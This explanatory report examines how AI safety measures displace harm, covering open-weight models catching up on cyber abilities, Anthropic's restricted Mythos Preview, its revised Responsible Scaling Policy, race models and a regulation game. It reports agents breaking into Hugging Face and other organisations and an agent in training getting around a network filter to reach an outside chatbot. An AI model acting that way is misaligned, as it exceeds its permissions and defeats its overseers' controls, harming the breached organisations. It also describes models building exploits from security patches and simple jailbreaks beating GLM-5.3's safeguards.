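About 40 per cent of the systems are still exposed if an uncovered model catches up after four months, and about 20 per cent if it takes seven. Four and seven months are the ends of AISI's range for the lag, so the uncertainty about the lag alone changes the number of targets by a factor of two.

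The patching rate matters just as much, and the original rate used here is invented. If owners patch half of the remaining systems every month, a four-month lag leaves 6 per cent exposed and a seven-month lag leaves 1 per cent. If they take a year to patch half, 79 and 67 per cent remain exposed, so attackers have plenty of targets after either lag. Some systems never get a patch, such as old hospital equipment whose maker has gone out of business. If a fifth of systems are never patched and the rest are patched at the original rate, 52 per cent remain exposed after four months and 36 per cent after seven.

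Defenders also have to find the flaws and write the fixes before patching can start. If this takes two months from the day the closed model is ready, only two or five months of patching remain, which leaves 63 or 31 per cent exposed.

Publishing a fix can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before it ships the update to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, to identify the flaws that such fixes repaired. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords when a Firefox user merely loaded a web page. It did this for six recent Firefox releases. Closed models can do the same. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them.

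Working out a flaw from its published fix is easier than finding the flaw unaided. An uncovered model can therefore exploit some flaws well before it could have found them, and for these the useful delay is shorter than the measured lag. A software company may then gain more from closing the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users than from another month of restrictions on AI models.

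Open-weight models also help defenders, which is easy to overlook when calculating displaced harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His point also supports delay, since defenders, who adapt more slowly, gain more from extra time.

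The delay can recur because frontier developers release a more capable model every few months. Each one makes it possible to find new flaws and starts a new period before open models catch up. If the lag stays at four months, defenders get a four-month head start each time, as long as the measure stays in place and they have access to the best models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders

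Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic's researchers say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to Mozilla's own much better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

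These are counts of flaws that people found or fixed. Estimating how much harm the head start prevented requires a fairly long inference, which depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found, how many they would have used, and how many users had installed the fixes by then. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, partly because some users are slow to update.

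The length of the head start is also disputed. Fasano and colleagues write that similarly capable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the invented patching rate, 40 per cent of systems would still have been exposed by then. But if GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by Barry's six to seven months, it only matched those of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, and the head start would have lasted longer than four months.

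The two sides may disagree partly because they compare different things. Fasano and colleagues look at whether a model can build a complete attack by itself, which GLM-5.3 can, while Epoch AI combines scores from several tests. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models without strong safeguards are dangerous. Its safeguard measurements are more specific. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts and never worked against the safeguarded Claude models in the same tests. Even someone who doesn't know how to modify a model's weights would have little trouble getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

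Z.ai published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security companies, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the invented patching rate, two more weeks would lower the exposed share from 40 to about 36 per cent. That is a small gain, but the delay burdened Z.ai very little.

The right comparison for Anthropic's restriction is unclear. It almost certainly prevented harm compared with releasing the model to everyone without safeguards. But Anthropic could also have released the model to everyone with strong safeguards, which would have let far more defenders use it, including small organisations that were unlikely to be invited. The number of flaws found isn't enough to tell whether the restriction did better than that, because the answer depends on how well the safeguards would have held up.

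### The June suspension and Kimi K3

The second case, the June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is harder to interpret. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the government ordered Anthropic only to keep foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights.

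The sequence of events doesn't establish that America's shutdown of two careful models caused a careless one to be released in their place. Moonshot must have started work on Kimi K3 long before the June order, so the model would very probably have appeared anyway. But the order could have pushed more people towards it.

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Part of the test measured how far a model could get towards a working attack using each of 41 real flaws in the component of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and couldn't complete the hardest stages. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

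The institutes measured the last step of the path, and Kimi K3 failed it for the most difficult attacks. An attacker who needed the abilities of Mythos 5 could not get them from Kimi K3, while one with simpler needs could already have used GLM-5.2, released in June. Kimi K3 therefore made a difference only to attackers whose attacks were too hard for GLM-5.2 but easy enough for Kimi K3, and nobody knows how many there are.

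A test of a model's abilities can't show how many people switched to it, and most of those who lost access in June were presumably ordinary customers. There may also have been little harm for the suspension to remove or displace, even if every attacker switched, because the public version of the models already had safeguards.

The suspension also took the models away from defenders, which the Mythos Preview restriction had avoided. While it lasted, defenders who relied on them had weaker tools, and open-weight models continued to improve. A measure that slows both sides equally doesn't produce the head start in the patching example.

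### Carbon leakage and crime hot spots

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, uses complex systems theory to argue that AI regulation tends to push harm to places where monitoring is weaker. This argument is a good reason to look for displacement, but it doesn't show how large the displacement is. Climate policy and policing have the same problem, and researchers have measured it there.

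When one group of countries puts a price on carbon emissions, factories may move to countries without one, or lose business to competitors there. Economists call this *carbon leakage* and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home, the same way d is calculated. In *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, a 2014 review of 25 modelling studies, Branger and Quirion found that most estimates lay between 5 and 25 per cent, with an average of 14. With a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6 per cent.

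Those are predictions from models, and studies of what actually happened are more mixed. Naegele and Zaklan's 2019 paper, *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, looked at trade in manufactured goods and found no evidence that the European carbon market had caused leakage. Permits were cheap for much of the period and many factories got them free, so companies had little reason to move. Aichele and Felbermayr's 2015 paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that countries that had accepted emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8 per cent more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries that had not. This suggests that some emissions moved, though it isn't a leakage rate.

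AI misuse could easily leak more than this, because a hacker can change models in an afternoon, while a steelworks costs billions to move and has to stay near ports and customers. But steel from another country is just as good, whereas a model that is six months behind may be less useful to the hacker. The comparison with carbon becomes less reassuring as that capability gap closes.

Setting conditions on market access, as the import charge does, could also reduce displacement. MacCarthy's proposal would require foreign open-weight models to meet the same safety requirements as American ones before anyone could offer them in the United States. The import charge works because customs officers can stop a shipment of steel at a port, but a model is a file, which is much harder to stop.

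The evidence from policing is more surprising. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, published by Weisburd and colleagues in 2006, studied two areas of Jersey City with a lot of street crime, one known for drugs and the other for prostitution. The police concentrated on these areas and left the surrounding blocks alone, while observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to record street activity. Crime and disorder fell in the surrounding blocks too, rather than moving there.

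Offenders had reasons not to move elsewhere. A drug dealer needs customers who know where to find him, and the next corner may belong to another dealer. Some offenders may also have been more cautious everywhere because they didn't know where the extra policing ended. The nearest AI equivalent would be an attacker who avoids all companies because he isn't sure which ones report suspicious users to the police. That uncertainty can't deter him from using a model on his own computer, where he knows nobody is watching.

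A much larger experiment in Bogotá had a different result. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to get twice as many police patrols, better services such as street lighting, both, or neither. Blattman and colleagues reported in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* that crime on the treated streets fell only modestly, and that much of it, especially property crime, seemed to move nearby. They could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 or 3 per cent. Murders and rapes, however, appeared to fall by about 5 per cent across the city.

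Determined misuse of AI may be more likely than impulsive misuse to move to uncovered models. A ransomware gang will switch models, while a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate after an argument may not bother. Street crime differs in a similar way. A thief who wants a phone can take one on the next street, but much violence grows out of a particular quarrel in a particular place, so it is less likely to move.

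## How rival developers respond when only some act

Rival developers, like users, can undo part of a safety measure. If one developer pauses training while it improves its safeguards, its rivals may overtake it, and they may be less careful. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and gave this as a main reason.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the new approach and the argument for it.

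### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument that a company does more harm than good by pausing alone depends on four conditions. Rivals must carry on during the pause, and they must be less careful than the company that pauses. That company must lose influence by falling behind, and the lost influence must have been worth more than the harm the pause prevents.

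As an invented example, suppose that whoever builds the first very powerful system decides the outcome. A careful company has a 30 per cent chance of being first, and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it is. A pause would cut that 20 per cent to 10. Any rival that came first would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Without the pause, total risk is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 27 per cent. If the pause halves the company's chance of being first, total risk is 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.3, also 27 per cent. The pause therefore lowers total risk if it reduces the company's chance of being first by less than half, and raises it if the reduction is larger.

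The assumption that rivals are less careful matters a great deal, because if they also had a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the pause could not raise total risk however far the company fell behind. The relevant rivals are the ones that would take the company's place, not the worst in the industry. If Anthropic stopped, most of its customers and staff would presumably go to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose grades from the Future of Life Institute are close to Anthropic's, rather than to the companies with failing grades.

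Influence is harder to quantify. Suppose the pause is short and lowers the company's chance of being first only from 30 to 25 per cent, so that total risk falls to 25 per cent. If rivals had been using the company's safety research, and losing it raised their chance of disaster from 30 to 33 per cent, total risk would be back at 27 per cent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI, especially when many developers can build it. That supports the idea that a careful developer at the frontier is valuable, but it does not support any particular estimate of that value.

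The argument also depends on how the risks from different developers combine. If any developer could lose control of a model, a company that stops running dangerous models removes its own part of the risk whatever the others do. Williams and colleagues add that two escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does this, for example, for future models that might let a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon without a world-leading specialist. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model protect it against theft by very capable attackers, which would probably require SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. Regardless of what other developers do, Anthropic promises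 only to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses of the model, and to give policymakers its findings on the most worrying ways to build such a weapon.

Anthropic makes some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing. Most also apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

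| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
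| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has such a model but weak or unknown safeguards | No promise to delay |

The bottom row, which describes the situation that worries people most, follows from the other rows but isn't in Anthropic's list. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the list doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to its leadership at the time.

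If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors' models already pose similar risks, it has to follow a stricter procedure. It must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with competitors is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic could still go ahead under these rules, but it would be hard to do so quietly.

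Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong future safeguards and let the company lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules give the same result if everyone is careful, but otherwise the starting point can matter. If three companies each promise to adopt a burdensome safeguard once the other two have it, they will keep the safeguard if they all start with it, but none will ever be required to adopt it if they all start without it.

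### Karnofsky's defence and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, thinks it was a mistake to let people believe that the original policy committed the company to pause alone. He wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for a given cost to the business. He fears that a rule that costs a company a great deal but adds little safety will turn its staff against safety rules in general.

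Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone might be a good idea in some circumstances, but he objects to a company promising to do it. He argues that some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the present political climate, he expects that many people would think the pausing company was deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also argues that it is very hard to write down in advance when a pause would be right, since this depends on the politics of the moment and on what evidence the company can show.

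The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger. If the company has to stop once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff will be tempted to argue that the model hasn't, and the evidence is often ambiguous. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

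Anthropic adds that some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites RAND's finding that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a strong argument against promising to reach that level on schedule, but a weaker one against promising to stop if the level cannot be reached, which was the purpose of the old commitment.

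Many critics see the change as a broken promise. Some say that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people made career decisions on that basis. They argue that a promise the company could rewrite whenever it became inconvenient never gave much assurance. If they are right, an evaluator should have rated the old pause commitment's efficacy as low from the start. Williams and Freund partly agree, since they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

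Another reply is that how careful a company is depends on what it does, and that can change. If a careful developer responds to a reckless one by moving just as fast, with only slightly better safeguards, there is much less reason to want it at the frontier. In the invented example, the company's own chance of causing a disaster would rise towards 30 per cent as it tried to keep up.

Critics also object that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as something it can't change. Governments listen to its executives on AI, so they could try to create that will by saying clearly that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund made a milder version of this point in early 2026, writing that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had. The company's draft federal bill of November 2026 partly answers this criticism.

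Anthropic gains commercially from concluding that it should keep going, which is a reason to examine its argument closely but not evidence that the argument is false. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They think openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one the company won't follow, or keeping it and then using an escape clause by insisting that the extra risk is small.

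### Whether a frontier company should close

Some critics argue that a frontier company should go much further than a pause by shutting down and announcing that it can't make its technology safe and doesn't want to be responsible for the consequences. Politicians could hardly dismiss this warning as marketing if it came from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that was giving up its business. Other companies would also find it harder to say that nobody else is willing to stop.

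If the company is more careful than its rivals, the direct effect of closing it is probably harmful, so the case for closing depends on what the announcement would achieve. In the earlier example, closing the careful company raises total risk from 27 to 30 per cent. Suppose the announcement could lead to an international agreement that halves the remaining risk to 15 per cent, and that there would be no agreement otherwise. Closing would then reduce risk overall only if it made the agreement more than 20 per cent likely. People who think governments are waiting for a dramatic signal may believe the chance is higher than that. If Karnofsky is right about the political climate, it is probably much lower.

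The public might not believe the announcement either. AI companies spend heavily, and many people would assume this one had run out of money and wanted a noble excuse. That risk would be smaller for OpenAI or Anthropic, which could easily find buyers or investors, than for a struggling laboratory.

In a less drastic version, the company would stop building more capable models but spend its remaining money on safety research and on persuading governments. It would keep some of the influence that Anthropic says a pause would destroy. Much safety research doesn't need the newest model, and other developers might give the company access to theirs. But its revenue would fall as its models aged, so it could continue only until its money ran out.

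### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between several teams to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

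A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. If enmity is 0, teams don't mind who wins safely, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going slightly below s − Δ. That is also roughly what overtaking is worth to the runner-up, since it is the chance that its AI would be safe. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore overtake if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

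s = Δ/e

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With a lead of 0.2 it is 75 per cent.

This supports part of Anthropic's argument. If a pause cuts a leader's lead from 0.4 to 0.3, the leader's safety level drops to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The leader itself becomes less careful because its rival is closer after the pause.

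The effect also depends on which team pauses, though. Suppose the runner-up is 0.2 behind the leader and the third team is 0.5 behind the leader. If the runner-up leaves the race, the leader can take more care, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 37.5 per cent. If the leader leaves instead, the old runner-up leads by 0.3, and the chance still falls, to 62.5 per cent. In the model, a leader that slows down but stays in the race can therefore leave a higher chance of disaster than one that shuts down.

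More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Lower enmity reduces the danger, and halving it brings the two-team figure down to 42 per cent.

A less obvious result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is only 50 per cent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that can't tell whether it is slightly behind has less reason to cut a precaution. Public rankings therefore have a drawback, but that doesn't mean companies should stop publishing test results, which also help regulators and defenders.

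In the model, every team has the same enmity, each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, and only the winner matters. The model omits customers, laws and agreements between teams. A team's caution depends only on its position in the race, not on its character. This fits the critics' view of caution better than Anthropic's picture of responsible and irresponsible developers.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

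Like Anthropic, other companies made promises that depended on their rivals. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these considered, explicitly or implicitly, how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models.

| Company | Wording in force in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones |
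| Anthropic | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels "may be adjusted", for example if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | A model is critical only if the threat would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
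| Amazon | Asks whether a model gives help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools" |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the other system exists and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with competitors' models when deciding whether it is dangerous in the first place. A competitor's careless release could therefore lead them to require weaker safeguards without having to announce that they had lowered any.

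These clauses have changed repeatedly. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. It broadened the clause in October 2024 and replaced the whole approach in February 2026. By contrast, in September 2025 Google DeepMind removed a line saying that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it kept the comparison with other developers for security. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its clause may change too.

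*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that several developers measure risk against competitors. It also finds that most use phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a company had broken such a promise.

Comparison with competitors is unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its standards because another airline has killed more people. European transport regulation has a comparative rule, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the baseline tends to rise. The AI clauses instead use the weakest capable competitor as the baseline.

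The clauses also require judgements that companies aren't well placed to make. A company has to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep their safeguards secret. A company with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right on each point would be right on all three only about half the time.

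A company that relaxed its safeguards might also be taking a legal risk. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to the case of a man who works at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would make him ill. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the man would have become ill without working at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company's position could be worse, since its earlier safeguards would prove that it knew about the danger.

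### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues think these clauses could weaken safety in two ways. One is a sudden race to the bottom, in which a developer releases a powerful model with poor safeguards and several others lower theirs within weeks to stay competitive.

For example, five companies might have safeguards that stop 90 per cent of misuse attempts when a sixth releases an equally capable model that stops 40 per cent. If the five follow OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the other developer, they could all weaken their safeguards until they stop only 45 per cent. Each would still be more protective than the sixth, but misusers who prefer one of the five would succeed in 55 per cent of attempts instead of 10. OpenAI also requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase. Under that condition, the five could relax their safeguards only if nearly all of those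 misusers would otherwise have switched to the sixth model.

Risk can rise gradually, in what Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog". Every company makes small changes that each add very little risk, and nobody adds them up. If five companies each make four decisions in a year, and each decision raises total risk by 2 per cent, risk is almost 50 per cent higher at the end of the year (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). No single decision looks important, particularly if each company compares itself with what its competitors were doing last month.

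A fixed baseline prevents much of this erosion in safety standards. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, for instance, is based on what a team could do with a model that it couldn't have done with the best AI of 2023, so the baseline doesn't shift if other developers become careless. Anthropic has also promised to disclose when it thinks its models pose a large risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk other developers have already created. Such disclosures would at least make gradual erosion visible.

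So far the evidence is more about developers' commitments than about the safeguards they have in place. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections in version 3.0, but weakened its commitment to stronger ones later. They worry that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new risk reports. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic said that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

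### When better safety leads to more risk

Developers also respond to their own safety improvements, sometimes by taking more risk elsewhere, which economists call *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel the benefit. Later research has found safety rules more effective. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless.

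AI developers may compensate more than drivers do, because their safety policies often include doing so. Under an if-then policy, a company may release a more capable model once it has the safeguards for it. Suppose new safeguards halve the risk from a given model, and the company responds by releasing a model that would be 1.5 times as dangerous with the same safeguards. The risk is then 75 per cent of its original level, so half of the gain is lost. Releasing a model twice as dangerous would have cancelled the whole gain.

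This outcome may be acceptable, since the public gets a more useful model at the same risk or a lower one. But an evaluator who compares the new model with and without its safeguards will overestimate how much they reduce risk, because the company might not have released that model without them.

In the race model, a team can cut its precautions enough to offset a safety improvement entirely. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader has a safety level of 0.4. If somebody invents a free technique that adds 0.1 to every team's safety, the leader cuts its precautions from 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster stays at 60 per cent. A large enough improvement still helps, because a team can't cut its precautions below zero.

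A related claim is that safety work by charities, universities and governments replaces work that companies would have paid for. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from insulting customers or being easy to trick. If a foundation spends $10 million on safety research, and companies would have funded $6 million of it anyway, the foundation has added only $4 million. The companies may well put the $6 million they saved into making their models more capable.

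Work is more likely to be replaced if it would pay for itself. A better content filter, for example, is more likely to be replaced than a study of whether a model would deceive its own developers. But even some filters might not have existed without outside pressure or a company policy. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like the RSP, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and false alarms annoyed customers. Anthropic also credits the policy with these filters. Both are describing their own work, and Karnofsky isn't sure that the filters deserved all the effort. Still, their accounts are some evidence that companies would not have done everything anyway.

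### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests.

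OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release, planned for October, of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's rivals mostly continued to release models. xAI released Grok 4.6 and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

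These releases don't show that anyone sped up, because the companies must have been working on the models for months. To detect a speedup, an outsider would need to know whether rivals started training runs earlier than planned, bought more computing power or shortened their safety tests after the pauses, and companies rarely publish this information. The releases also don't rule out that the pauses had some influence. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei's call in September to pace the frontier, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

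The August pauses are a poor test of the loss of influence that Anthropic fears, because they were short and covered only part of the work, and two of the leading companies paused at about the same time. On 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model on Epoch AI's index. A company can evidently stop some training for two weeks without falling behind. The September pause was broader and cost OpenAI a planned release, so it is closer to the case Anthropic describes. But OpenAI stopped because it had lost control of an agent, which gives its rivals less reason to follow than if it had found a danger they all shared.

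## Rules that bind only one layer of the supply chain

Suppliers, like rivals, can undo part of a safety measure. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually adapts a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. If the law makes only the software company responsible for safety, the developer may do less safety work and leave the rest to its customer.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds, in a game-theory model, that a weak rule for the software company alone can make the product less safe than no rule would. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the paper in July 2026, and Yildirim (2026) reported it for the technology site Gizmodo under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. That headline is too broad, because in the model a weak rule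 for the developer alone never makes the product less safe than no rule would.

### The players and their payoffs

The game has a *maker*, which trains the general-purpose model, and a *specialist*, which adapts it for one use. A regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the maker's model, the finished product or both. The maker then chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add to each. Either firm can stay out, in which case there is no product and both earn nothing.

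In the simplest version, the firms invest only in safety. Write β0 for the safety of the maker's model and β1 for the safety of the finished product. Revenue is r·β1, and the maker receives a share δ of it. Each firm pays for its own work:

maker's payoff = δ·r·β1 − c0·β0²

specialist's payoff = (1−δ)·r·β1 − c1·(β1−β0)²

The squares mean that each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. The constants c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each firm. Customers pay more for a safer product, so both firms would invest in some safety even without a rule.

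The specialist moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. It adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at (1−δ)·r/(2·c1). The maker anticipates this and invests δ·r/(2·c0). If r, c0 and c1 are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each firm contributes 0.25, the product's safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

### How a weak rule backfires

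In an example constructed from these equations, the regulator requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 0.40, below the 0.50 the firms already reach. If the maker invests nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.40. The specialist's share of the revenue is 0.20 and its costs are 0.16, so it earns 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. The maker earns 0.20, slightly more than before, so it stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

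Without the rule, the maker would lose money by doing this. The specialist would add only its usual 0.25, and the maker would earn 0.125. The floor guarantees that the specialist will do more, so the maker can do less without losing money.

The rule raises the specialist's safety work by 0.15, from 0.25 to 0.40, but the maker has already withdrawn 0.25. Measured in units of safety, displacement is therefore about 167 per cent. An inspector who visited only the specialist would see a 60 per cent increase in safety work and think the rule was a success.

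In this case, a floor below 0.375 changes nothing, a floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and a higher floor makes it safer. The possible damage grows with the maker's share of the revenue. Safety can fall to 0.45 if the maker gets 20 per cent, and to about 0.30 if it gets 80 per cent.

A regulator could easily set a floor in the harmful range by accident, especially if one floor applies to many products. Laufer and colleagues give an example in which three specialists face the same floor, and safety falls in two of the three domains and in total.

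The table compares several rules, again with an equal split of revenue. The first and last rows are examples from the paper, and the others follow from its equations.

| Rule | Maker's safety | Final safety | Maker earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist only, floor of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist only, floor of 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
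| Maker only, floor of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Both, floors of 0.50 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

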